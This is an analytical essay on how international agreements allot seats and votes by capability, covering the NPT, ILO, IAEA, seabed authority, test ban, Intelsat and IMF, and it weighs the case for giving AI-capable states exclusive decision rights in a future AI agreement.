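France and China counted as nuclear-weapon states for 22 years before they joined the treaty, because the definition depends on a state's history, not its membership. They had no veto in that time, since Article VIII(2) counts only parties, but they could have gained one at any time by joining. Although the treaty favoured them, China had called it discriminatory, and the French embassy in Washington had objected in a note quoted by Dombey that it "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest. France still promised to behave as if it had signed.

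India falls outside the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state only because its first nuclear explosion was in 1974, after the cutoff of 1 January 1967. India described the explosion as peaceful, but the purpose makes no difference because the definition also covers any "other nuclear explosive device". To join the treaty now, India, Pakistan and Israel would have to give up their nuclear weapons.

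South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and revealed two years after joining the treaty that it had built them. Timerbaev attributes its status as a non-nuclear-weapon state to its never having detonated a device. Even if it had, the cutoff date of 1 January 1967 would have excluded it from the nuclear-weapon states, because it built its weapons in the 1970s and 1980s.

Article IX(3) does not cover the division of a nuclear-weapon state, which became an issue when the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all had Soviet weapons on their territory, and Kazakhstan also had a Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk. Each of the three might have argued that it had inherited a share of the Soviet record. Instead, they promised in May 1992 to join the treaty as non-nuclear states. In 1968 the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, had considered the opposite case, a union of states.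 He told the Senate that a federal European state which controlled its own defence could succeed to the nuclear status of one of its members. A state can therefore still enter the closed category by succession, although it can no longer qualify by testing a weapon.

North Korea was a non-nuclear party when it announced its withdrawal. Whether it followed the proper procedure is still disputed. Either way, it is a non-nuclear state under Article IX(3), but the closed category could not keep it from getting weapons. While the treaty was awaiting UN approval, an American official had warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside it, then leave and quickly build a bomb. A party can withdraw with only three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger.

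India has gained some of the benefits of NPT membership without joining. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, agreed to allow nuclear trade with India. No one had to amend the NPT, because the group makes its own rules.

### India's objection, in public and in private

India led the campaign against letting the nuclear powers go on making weapons. Its delegates distinguished *horizontal proliferation*, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, from *vertical proliferation*, the growth of existing arsenals. The treaty banned only horizontal proliferation. India's representative, V. C. Trivedi, argued that this treated a consequence as the cause, because the arms race drove other states to want the bomb. At one stage India suggested that the first article should prohibit all states from producing nuclear weapons.

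According to Shaker, the co-chairs did not really contest the idea of vertical proliferation. They replied that agreements on their own arsenals would take time, and that the problem would grow more dangerous if a non-proliferation treaty had to wait for those agreements. This is a reasonable argument for signing the limited treaty first, but it gives no assurance that further agreements will follow.

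India used its best-known phrase, "atomic apartheid", to attack a US proposal rather than the treaty as a whole. At the time, some governments hoped to use nuclear explosions for large construction projects. The United States proposed to supply them commercially to states that the treaty would bar from making their own devices, and the Indian delegate M. A. Husain called this apartheid and a "super-monopoly". The offer remains in Article V.

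Husain was more candid at home. *NPT@50*, a study by the Indian defence institute IDSA, draws on government papers from April 1968, including a note of 11 April in which Husain wrote as if the government had already decided not to sign. He doubted the complaint about vertical proliferation, since most of the negotiating states saw the treaty as a measure against the spread of weapons, but he advised repeating it to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". He called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable". He also warned against overemphasising the threat from China, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering India more security guarantees.

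A committee of senior officials then recommended voting for stronger disarmament clauses while saying that the clauses did not go far enough. P. N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, wrote that India had to judge the treaty "in terms of our interests". A few months earlier, Gandhi had told Canada's High Commissioner that, with China and Pakistan on India's borders, she saw no alternative to keeping open the option of producing nuclear weapons.

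These papers make it doubtful that a fairer treaty would have brought India in. The head of its atomic energy commission, Vikram Sarabhai, listed terms he could support, including a freeze on the nuclear powers' arsenals and equal rules on peaceful explosions. But a government that worried it might receive security guarantees was probably not looking for better terms. Moving the cut-off would not have helped either, because India had nothing to test until 1974.

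India's private motives don't refute its public argument, though. Other governments, including some that joined the treaty, complained of the same inequality. American intelligence reported that Italy was unhappy about the "second-class status" of the non-nuclear countries. Sweden was very critical of the exemption for the nuclear powers and worked to improve the text.

### The bargain in Articles IV and VI

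The non-nuclear states received two promises in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits countries that can help them develop it to do so. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

Timerbaev recounts that the co-chairs' drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble until the non-nuclear states insisted on an article, which became Article VI. In September 1967 Mexico submitted a version that listed specific goals, including the destruction of all existing stocks. The co-chairs used it as their model but took out the list. Sweden then got them to add the reference to an early date and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". Romania wanted the nuclear powers to take concrete measures within five years,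 but the Soviet Union rejected this.

The resulting duty to negotiate has no deadline and no penalty. India called it an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". The International Court of Justice, however, held unanimously in a 1996 advisory opinion that the negotiations must also reach a conclusion.

For a time, the non-nuclear states could put some pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. Italy and West Germany had resisted a permanent treaty, and the compromise was the vote after 25 years. The parties could not vote to end the treaty, but they could have extended it for a fixed period and then judged the nuclear powers' progress before extending it again.

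In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Many developing countries feared that this would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals for ever, so the decision came with commitments to strengthen reviews of the treaty, agree a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. China and the United States are among the states that have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Since the 1995 extension, the non-nuclear states have no longer been able to withhold renewal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

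The nuclear powers have taken some steps towards disarmament. At the height of the Cold War, the American and Soviet stockpiles together reached 60,000 to 80,000 warheads, by an estimate Timerbaev cites. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, a narrower category than total stockpiles, and both met the limit in 2018. The treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest arsenals are now without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. No nuclear-armed states are negotiating new limits, and Kimball thinks none of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

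The parties met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time running they failed to agree on a final document. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put his last draft forward. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

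The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled about one another's arsenals but worked together on Article VI, removing one specific commitment after another from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had been removed by the final version, including the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. A call for "constructive dialogue" remained. However, most of the parties kept a passage supporting the test ban despite American opposition.

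When a conference fails, the states that want new disarmament commitments lose more than the nuclear powers, which keep their weapons with or without a final document.

Iran's future in the treaty is also uncertain. The IAEA has found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran replies that two nuclear-armed states attacked a country without nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the country had not decided whether to leave, according to IANS's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior* (2026). In November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a serious national demand, according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV.

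### Few new nuclear states, and a lasting grievance

In 1963 a secret Pentagon memorandum named eight countries that would probably be able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India and Israel later built them, while Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. President Kennedy worried that year that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although the IAEA thinks that nearly thirty could build a bomb.

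It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. The National Security Archive cites the Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard, who think there would be many more nuclear states without the treaty. The Archive also cites Etel Solingen, who gives the treaty some credit but suspects that leaders' need to survive politically at home mattered more. American pressure, for example, stopped Taiwan's secret programme.

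The treaty also has few nuclear-armed members partly because of who joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to be free to develop weapons. Membership did not stop Iraq from running a secret programme, or North Korea from leaving. But some countries gave up an option they valued. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected in 1968 to renouncing nuclear weapons for 25 years, and the country's atomic energy officials were confident they could build a bomb at short notice. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in 1973, after a change of government.

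The effect of the closed date is even harder to isolate. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested when a test could no longer bring status under the treaty, so that status cannot have been their main reason. The date may have mattered more by reassuring their neighbours. Pakistan refused to sign unless India did, and American officials expected Argentina and Chile to stay out if Brazil did. If each new test had brought legal recognition, a state that kept its promise would have risked a rival gaining both the bomb and a veto.

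The closed category has created a grievance that the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides no way to settle. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons for all its parties, and it entered into force in 2021. The five nuclear-weapon states oppose it.

A closed category also leaves the newer nuclear powers outside the rules, because they can join the treaty only by disarming. The NPT forbids its parties to supply a non-nuclear state with equipment for producing weapons-usable material unless the material is under safeguards. Pakistan has never been bound by that rule, and in the 1980s Iran began secretly buying enrichment technology from Pakistani suppliers.

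## Seats and votes by rank or share of capability

The NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states closed in 1967. Other agreements repeatedly compare their members' capabilities, so a state can gain or lose a seat or share of the votes as its relative capability changes. Governments tried this in 1919, when they founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) to set standards for working conditions.

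### The ILO's states of "chief industrial importance"

At the Paris peace conference, Britain's representative wanted the five main victors of the First World War to have permanent places on the ILO's Governing Body. Belgium's representative did not think winning a war qualified a country for one. The compromise in the Treaty of Versailles gave eight of the twelve government seats to the members "of the chief industrial importance" and left any dispute about which members those were to the Council of the League of Nations (reprinted in the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*).

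The treaty did not define industrial importance, so a committee in London chose seven measures. Gidney, in *The Development Dichotomy*, reconstructs how it combined them. The leading state on each measure scored 100, and the others scored in proportion. A state's total was

S = 2(P + H + M) + R + p + h + r

where P is its industrial population, H the horsepower its industry used, M its merchant fleet and R the length of its railways. The small letters stand for relative measures: the share of the population in industry, horsepower per head, and railway length per square kilometre.

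India was a British colony but a separate member of the ILO, and its delegation protested within days of the first selection. The committee's later figures on the matter in dispute cover eighteen states, excluding the United States, which had not joined.

| State | Points for size (P, H, M, R) | Points for relative measures (p, h, r) | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 659.6 | 194.9 | 854.5 | 1 |
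| Belgium | 64.5 | 209.9 | 274.4 | 6 |
| Japan | 195.0 | 59.2 | 254.2 | 7 |
| India | 238.7 | 13.8 | 252.5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 37.1 | 176.4 | 213.5 | 9 |
| Denmark | 25.9 | 93.1 | 119.0 | 14 |

India would have ranked fourth on size alone, but seventeenth on the relative measures alone, with Belgium first. India's delegation mocked the relative measures by imagining a model state in a Geneva garden, whose industrial population fitted on one chair and whose total population fitted on two. The delegation said the committee's method would make this the fourth industrial state in the world.

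In 1919 the committee barely used its own measures. Its British member admitted that the committee lacked the data and had picked the states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". Switzerland got a seat for its historic role in labour regulation. The American representative opposed seats for India and Canada, at a time when many Americans resented the British Empire's six votes in the League. When the United States stayed out, the Governing Body temporarily gave the American seat to Denmark, partly because it wanted a northern European country.

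India appealed to the League Council, which called in 1920 for better measures. The ILO consulted the statistician Corrado Gini, who proposed eight, including migration, foreign trade and net production. The committee thought these were better than the original seven, but went back to the originals because governments could not supply reliable figures for the new ones.

It then offered the Council two ways to combine the seven measures. Adding the index scores put India eighth, just enough for a seat. Adding each state's ranks put it eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. Ranks ignore the size of a gap, so having eight times as many industrial workers as Switzerland helped India only by the number of places between them. India claimed 20 million industrial workers, but the ILO, which left out artisans and most farm workers, counted 8 million.

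In September 1922 the Council gave seats to India and Canada and removed Switzerland and Denmark. The resulting eight were the top eight by index score, but the Council reported that political considerations had also counted. Britain sat on the Council and backed India, whose campaign British officials had largely run. India's representative had privately threatened India's contribution to the League's budget. The French member conceded that the man in the street would call India a greater industrial state than Sweden. The New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922) reported that the British Empire now had three of the eight seats.

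Weeks later an ILO commission proposed cutting the reserved seats to six, because nobody disputed the top six. The annual conference voted 62 to 8 to keep all eight. The ILO has since changed its measures several times, and since 1983 it has used gross domestic product (GDP), which favours large economies over rich ones. India's Ministry of Labour and Employment says India has held a non-elective seat since 1922 and is now one of ten states with one. The Governing Body discussed the method for choosing these states again at its 356th session, according to *India's intervention on GB.356/INS/5*, from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN.

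### The "most advanced" members of the IAEA Board

The founders of the IAEA also wanted the leading states on its Board, but they did not list measures for ranking them. The Statute of 1957 reserved places for the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", counting uranium production as part of the comparison, and for the leading member in each region that had none of the five. It gave two more places to uranium producers and named the candidates: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal.

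The Board soon found the phrase hard to apply. In 1962 Argentina made its third challenge to Brazil's designation as the most advanced member in Latin America. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the Board appointed three experts, who asked both governments for evidence and concluded that there was not enough to call either country the most advanced. By then the two countries had agreed to take turns in the designated seat, with the other holding one of the region's elected seats. The arrangement lasted, although Mexico objected to it.

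The Board did not try to weigh the evidence on South Africa, which had held the regional seat since 1957. In September 1976 the General Conference, where every member has a vote, asked the Board to review South Africa's seat. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), called the apartheid government unacceptable as Africa's representative and noted that it had no nuclear co-operation with the rest of the continent. South Africa replied the same day, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, source materials and geography.

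South Africa had the better case on the wording of the Statute. Its rival, Egypt, had a very modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium. In June 1977 the Board nevertheless designated Egypt as the most advanced member in Africa, by 19 votes to 13 with one abstention. Fischer calls the decision "patently political" and also thinks South Africa was bound to lose the seat eventually because of revulsion against apartheid. South Africa got it back in 1995, with Egypt's agreement, after apartheid had ended.

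This was possible because a 1973 amendment had moved the Middle East out of the region it shared with Africa. In the combined region, the only credible alternative to South Africa was Israel, which the Arab members would not have accepted. After the change, the Board could choose another African state. South Africa had foreseen this and opposed the amendment.

The result is hard to regret, but any majority could use the same method. The Board made a finding about technology that hardly anyone can have believed, instead of seeking a rule about conduct that would have applied to everyone. The vagueness that allowed this is less useful against a state whose technical lead is beyond dispute, which may partly explain why the Board designated Russia again in 2026 despite the European Union's protest.

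Western European countries set the criterion aside more amicably. In the late 1960s, Italy and West Germany argued that they deserved permanent seats because they expected to bear much of the burden of inspections under the NPT. An Italian proposal raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine, and both countries gained seats when it took effect in 1973. In the early 1980s, Belgium, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland persuaded Italy to share its seat in rotation, so the seat no longer depended on which of them was most advanced. Belgium replaced Italy in 1983. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italy closed its nuclear power plants, and the other four stopped building new ones or decided to phase out those they had. Fischer observes that the five countries showed few signs of embarrassment about holding a seat meant for leading nuclear states.

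### Thirty million dollars for a seabed claim

Investment is easier to measure than advancement, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, came with an investment threshold set in dollars. The Convention put the minerals of the deep seabed under a new International Seabed Authority. Several states and companies had already spent heavily searching for *nodules*, lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel and copper, and wanted some protection for that investment.

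Resolution II of the conference created the status of *pioneer investor* for them. An applicant had to have spent at least $30 million, in constant 1982 dollars, on this kind of work before 1 January 1983, including at least a tenth on locating and surveying the site it claimed. Developing countries had until 1 January 1985. A registered pioneer had the exclusive right to explore its area and priority over other applicants when mining began, but the status carried no vote.

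The negotiators knew who would pass the resolution's seemingly neutral numerical test. The text named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, and described four Western consortia by the nationality of their companies. The later date gave developing countries a short period in which they could still meet the threshold, and a reason to spend quickly.

The resolution let the applicant's government certify the spending, without requiring an independent audit. A company could apply only if a state that had signed the Convention sponsored it. This condition turned out to matter more than the spending requirement, as the United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign and none of the four consortia registered. India became the first pioneer investor in 1987, followed by France, Japan and the Soviet Union. The commission that was setting up the Authority later relaxed the date for developing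 countries, and China registered in 1991 and South Korea in 1994.

The Convention used rank to allocate decision rights. Four of the 36 seats on the Authority's Council go to members chosen from the eight states with the largest investments in seabed mining. These four members form one of several blocs, and Forethought notes that substantive decisions need a majority in each bloc as well as two-thirds of the Council. Three of the four can therefore block a decision that the rest of the Council supports. The United States still stayed out because, in Forethought's account, it could not get weighted voting.

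A spending threshold is the closest precedent for an AI threshold in FLOP, because both measure what a developer put in rather than what it produced. Nobody had mined the seabed commercially when the pioneer investors registered, and nobody has done so under the International Seabed Authority since.

### The 44 states that can hold up the test ban

Under Article XIV, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only after 44 listed states have ratified it. This requirement was meant to ensure that the treaty would bind no state until it bound every state with the technical base for a bomb. The listed states took part in the 1996 session of the Geneva disarmament conference as members and appeared in the IAEA's published tables of power and research reactors.

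More than 170 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are not among them. Besides China, the United States and Russia, they are Egypt, Iran and Israel, which signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which never signed. India objected to the clause during the negotiations.

Each of the nine can block the treaty by not ratifying it. A state must join the NPT and accept its rules to hold a veto over amendments, but any listed state can keep the test ban from taking effect, even if it wants no part of it. The drafters required every capable state to ratify because a ban without India or China would have worried their neighbours. But this gave the most power to the states with the least interest in the treaty. Requiring, say, 40 of the 44 to ratify would have let the others go ahead without the last few, though nine holdouts would still block the treaty today.

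The list also reflects the state of nuclear technology in the mid-1990s. It includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of a research reactor in Kinshasa, but not the United Arab Emirates, which has run a large nuclear power station since 2020.

### Votes that follow use: Intelsat and the IMF

Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, came closest to having votes that adjusted automatically, and it has since become a model for a proposed AI body. In 1964 the United States was far ahead in the technology and could have built a satellite system alone. According to Forethought, the United States was willing to give up some control for the public-relations benefits of an international organisation.

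Intelsat's interim agreement gave the American company Comsat 61 per cent of the votes, Western European countries about 30.5 per cent, and Australia, Canada and Japan together 8.5 per cent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. If a proposal was still undecided after 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent, which Australia, Canada and Japan could supply without any European country. Everyone's share shrank as more countries joined, but newcomers could take no more than 17 per cent in total. The American share could therefore never fall below 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent.

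The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, removed that floor. Intelsat now recalculated each member's share every year according to how much that member used the satellites. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and substantive decisions normally needed two-thirds. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s. The United States lost its majority and came to need allies, and the members did not have to renegotiate the agreement each time the American share fell.

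Tying votes to satellite use was easier because Intelsat charged its members for that use and so already had the figures. It also helped that a member's share determined its investment as well as its votes, so a country whose share fell had less capital to provide. A member could inflate its share only by paying to use more satellite capacity.

The IMF has a formula too, but its members do not have to follow it. The formula calculates a quota for each member as

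Q = (0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

where Y is a blend of GDP at market exchange rates and GDP adjusted for price levels, O is openness to trade and payments, V is the variability of receipts and capital flows, and R is reserves. Each is the member's share of the world total. The exponent slightly compresses the differences, so a member with ten times another's weighted total gets a calculated quota only about nine times as large.

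The IMF's quota formula gives a starting point for negotiation. Changing quotas takes the same majority as amending the IMF's articles, so the United States can also block any change to the shares that give it its veto. In 2010 the members agreed to move votes towards emerging economies, but the reform did not take effect until January 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it. In 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by half, which left the shares unchanged. China has about 6 per cent of the votes and roughly a sixth of the world's output.

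### Adding seats instead of taking them away

The IAEA considered replacing the verbal criteria for seats on its Board with numerical ones, but abandoned the idea. In 1982 Spain proposed that the Agency designate the members with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, which the Agency could verify. Spain expected 20 members to qualify the next year and 23 by 1987. Mayhew records that developing countries largely ignored the proposal and kept asking for more elected seats. A working group then tried dividing up the Board in six ways: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium and other source materials, and financial contribution. In 1988 it reported "the futility of adopting any single factor".

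The ILO's experience suggests that using several factors would not have ended the argument either. India, Switzerland and Poland each knew which measures suited it, and Poland, with its limited access to the sea, wanted merchant shipping left out. The ILO's published measures did let India show that it ranked above Switzerland and that Denmark did not belong in the top eight, and India had somewhere to appeal. South Africa could show that it had more uranium than Egypt, but the states that would judge the point were the ones voting against it.

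States have seldom lost their seats when their capability is regularly reassessed. The IAEA Board designates the most advanced member states for seats every year, yet in 1969 the United States was already referring to "11 de facto permanent members". When other countries caught up, the existing members usually added seats for them. They raised the number of seats for the most advanced states from five to nine to accommodate Italy and West Germany, and to ten when China joined in 1984. The Board backed the extra seat for China unanimously and without discussion. By then, African and Asian members had spent seven years asking for a few more elected seats, without success.

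Enlarging the Board is difficult because each enlargement needs an amendment. In 1999 the General Conference approved one that would expand the Board from 35 members to 43. Two-thirds of the Agency's members have to accept it, and as membership has grown, the number required has risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, when 68 had accepted. By Mayhew's count, the amendment has gained fewer than two acceptances a year.

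## The argument for giving capable states the decisions

Governments that hold reserved seats rarely set out their case in full, but it usually comes to something like this:

1. An agreement on an activity works only if the states able to carry out that activity comply.
2. Those states comply only if they control the rules.
3. Every further decision-maker makes agreement more costly.
4. An agreement can protect outsiders' interests without giving them a vote.

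So the decisions should go to the capable states, and only to them.

Premises 1 and 2 support giving capable states a vote, but the restriction "only to them" depends entirely on premises 3 and 4. Someone could therefore accept that capable states should have a vote without accepting that everyone else should be denied one.

### How many states have to comply

An agreement can be worth having even if some states ignore it. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, imagined a group in which each person chooses whether to hold back from something. Each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but everyone gains when more of the others hold back. Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who, if they all hold back, end up better off than if nobody had, even though the rest benefit without holding back.

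Suppose there are ten states, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 and gives 2 to every state, including itself. Two restrained states would each gain 4 and lose 5, so a pact between them would leave both worse off. Three would each gain 6 and lose 5, so k is 3. The seven states outside the pact would each gain 6 and lose nothing. The three members may resent this, but they are better off with the pact than without it.

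Whether k is the number that matters depends on what the agreement is for. Schelling points out that if whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough ships to spread the cost. If they want to limit the catch, the number of ships outside the agreement matters instead, because with enough indiscriminate hunting, whalers who show restraint can't be better off, however many of them there are. An AI agreement could resemble either case. Five governments could share the cost of developing safety tests and benefit even if nobody else paid. But an agreement to stop anyone from training a type of dangerous model could fail if one capable state trained one anyway.

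Everyone in Schelling's model is identical. Because states are unequal, it is more useful to look for the *smallest sufficient group*, meaning the smallest set of states whose compliance would achieve the agreement's purpose whatever the others did. Any few rich countries might be enough for safety tests, but the group for a ban includes every state that could break it.

One state might sometimes be enough to sustain cooperation. Hegemonic stability theory, as Gowa (2011) describes it in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, treated free trade as a public good whose reliable supply depended on a particular distribution of power. On this theory, a dominant state could gain so much from open trade that it would sustain the system largely by itself. But later formal models showed that cooperation can survive the dominant state's decline, and that the group can even end up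 better off, with the benefits shared more fairly. A threshold that only the leader can pass may therefore be stricter than necessary.

The strongest objection to premise 1 is that it relies on the wrong kind of capability. States that cannot carry out an activity can sometimes stop it. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has a company training models at the frontier, but developers elsewhere depend on both. A state that hosts a data centre can also send in inspectors or cut off the power, which the developer's home government may be unable to do from abroad.

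Some proposals for governing AI already rely on these suppliers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several treat the supply of advanced chips much as nuclear agreements treat the material for bombs. If an agreement is enforced through chip supply, it seems odd to give the states that supply the chips no say.

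A defender of the argument can reply by widening premise 1 to cover any state whose refusal would defeat the agreement. The founders of the IAEA did something like this when they gave Board seats to uranium producers. I think this reply works, but it would make training compute alone the wrong measure, because a chip supplier with almost no training compute could still defeat the agreement by refusing.

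### Do capable states need control?

A state that could manage well without an agreement has little reason to join one in which others can outvote it. The United States stayed out of the seabed regime partly for this reason. Koremenos and colleagues require an institution's rules to be "incentive compatible", meaning that members must gain from taking part over the long run or they will abandon it. They also conjecture that control becomes more unequal as members' contributions become more unequal.

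But a state can gain from rules without controlling them. The economist Danny Quah, in an essay for the IMF (2025), argues that incentive compatibility must replace "the idea that size matters" if the international system is to last. On this view, countries of any size will support rules that visibly benefit them, and the task is to find such rules rather than the right leaders.

There is some evidence that states will join agreements they don't control. Britain and the Netherlands both joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which weights votes by contributions, although Forethought puts their voting shares at only about 3 and 1 per cent. Joining was a fairly easy decision, since a development bank cannot order its members to stop doing anything. Japan and West Germany faced a harder one with the NPT. Both had the industry to build nuclear weapons, and both accepted the treaty's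 ban without a permanent veto over amendments. But they had American protection, and the treaty offered access to civil nuclear technology in return.

The best reply is that a state's gains from an agreement depend on the rules staying roughly as they are. AI changes quickly, so an agreement would need frequent revision, and a government that likes the present rules cannot know what a majority will want in five years. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states are risk-averse when they create institutions. A risk-averse state might well refuse an agreement it expected to benefit from if a later vote could change the rules to its disadvantage.

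This supports a weaker claim than premise 2, namely that capable states need assurance that the rules will not change to their disadvantage. A veto over new obligations would provide that assurance. A right to withdraw might also provide it, since, as Koremenos and colleagues note, it limits how much a state can lose by giving up its veto. Neither requires the capable states to make all the decisions.

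The argument also leaves out a drawback of control: states that write their own rules can make compliance easy by writing weak ones. The five nuclear-weapon states, for example, must negotiate about disarmament but have no deadline. If the governments with the leading AI developers set the limits on training, they might comply fully with limits that never stop a training run. A modest rule that the strongest states follow can still be better than a strict one they ignore, but only if there is some way to tighten it later, and the same states could veto that.

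### The cost of another vote

Koremenos and colleagues expect negotiations to become slower and more cumbersome as the number of actors grows. Part of the reason is that the number of pairs that might need to settle their differences grows faster than the number of states. Five states form 10 pairs, while 29 form 406.

When decisions must be unanimous, adding states makes deadlock much more likely. Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. Five states would all accept it 77 per cent of the time, but 29 states would do so only 23 per cent of the time. In practice states follow their allies, so their decisions are not independent, but the example shows how a group of mostly agreeable states can still deadlock.

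Frustration with large negotiations has made small ones popular. The writer Moisés Naím recommends *minilateralism*, bringing together the smallest number of countries needed to solve a problem. In climate policy, Falkner (2015) lists proposals for clubs of major powers and concludes that the idea has moved from the margins to the centre of the debate.

However, the result in the example of the 29 states depends more on the voting rule than on the number of voters. If 20 of the 29 were enough to pass the proposal, it would pass almost every time. The European Union moved towards qualified majority voting as it grew. Forethought cites a survey in which people working at international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. A central secretariat can also replace many separate negotiations with one. *Multilateralism with small and large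 numbers* (2009) recounts how the United States promoted a form of multilateralism with relatively low barriers to participation after 1945. Broad membership therefore need not prevent states from building institutions.

Adding a state can make agreement easier. Suppose X and Y can agree only on terms that favour Y. If Z joins, X might accept a poor deal with Y because it gets a good one with Z. Koremenos and colleagues see this as one advantage of trade agreements with many members.

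But majority voting increases the losses that states suffer when others outvote them, which the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, cited by Forethought, call *exploitation costs*. Capable states have the most to lose from being outvoted on AI, so they may refuse majority voting even though it would make a large membership workable. About 45 per cent of post-war international organisations used majority voting, but security organisations were more likely to require unanimity.

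One possible compromise is a *double majority*, in which a proposal needs a majority of all members and a majority of the capable ones. This gives capable states a collective veto without excluding anybody else, but a proposal can then fail on either count. Naím proposes starting with a small group and admitting any country willing to follow its rules. That speeds up the first agreement, but latecomers have to accept rules they did not help write, as new consultative parties did in Antarctica.

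### Outsiders without a vote

An agreement could protect outsiders who have no vote by giving them a right to speak at meetings, a share of the benefits or access to an independent court. "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz describes, combines domestic regulation of frontier AI with broad sharing of its benefits. It would also restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that do not take part, which would put them at a serious disadvantage.

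Many people would object that being well treated is not enough. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Medieval lawyers took up a similar Roman maxim, that what touches all should be approved by all. The principle appeals to people because they generally know and defend their own interests better than others do for them. If an advanced model caused mass unemployment or helped someone to make a biological weapon, countries with no AI industry could suffer as much as the country that trained it.

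Critics of the principle have mainly attacked its breadth. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks all five should vote on it. Being affected by a decision does not give a person the right to take part in it if it properly belongs to someone else.

The principle is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who decides. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that the principle, applied consistently, would have to include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. Goodin was willing to accept something close to this, but others take it as a reason to give up the principle.

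Some critics prefer an *all-subjected principle*, under which only those who have to obey a rule have a claim to help make it. This is narrower, since it gives a country no vote on a treaty it has not joined. But it still counts against most capability thresholds. An agreement that binds 100 states and lets only ten decide violates the principle, because the other 90 must obey rules they cannot vote on.

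Nozick's example seems less persuasive for AI than for marriage. A person may choose her own spouse, but it is far from obvious that a government may decide alone to impose a risk on other countries. Even Koremenos and colleagues, who are explaining how self-interested states behave rather than making a moral argument, count a state as relevant to an issue if other states' actions affect it. In their example, sulphur from factories in the American Midwest falls as acid rain in eastern Canada, which makes Canada relevant however little sulphur it produces.

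A capable state could reply that one vote among 190 protects nobody. A small country can lose every vote in a large assembly, and might prefer a guaranteed supply of AI services to a vote that rarely changes the outcome. This is reasonable, but the guarantee offers little protection if the states with votes can repeal it. To secure the guarantee, the agreement would have to let outsiders block changes to it, and that power is itself a decision right. Premise 4 is therefore most convincing when outsiders have a limited veto, which is not quite the premise as stated.

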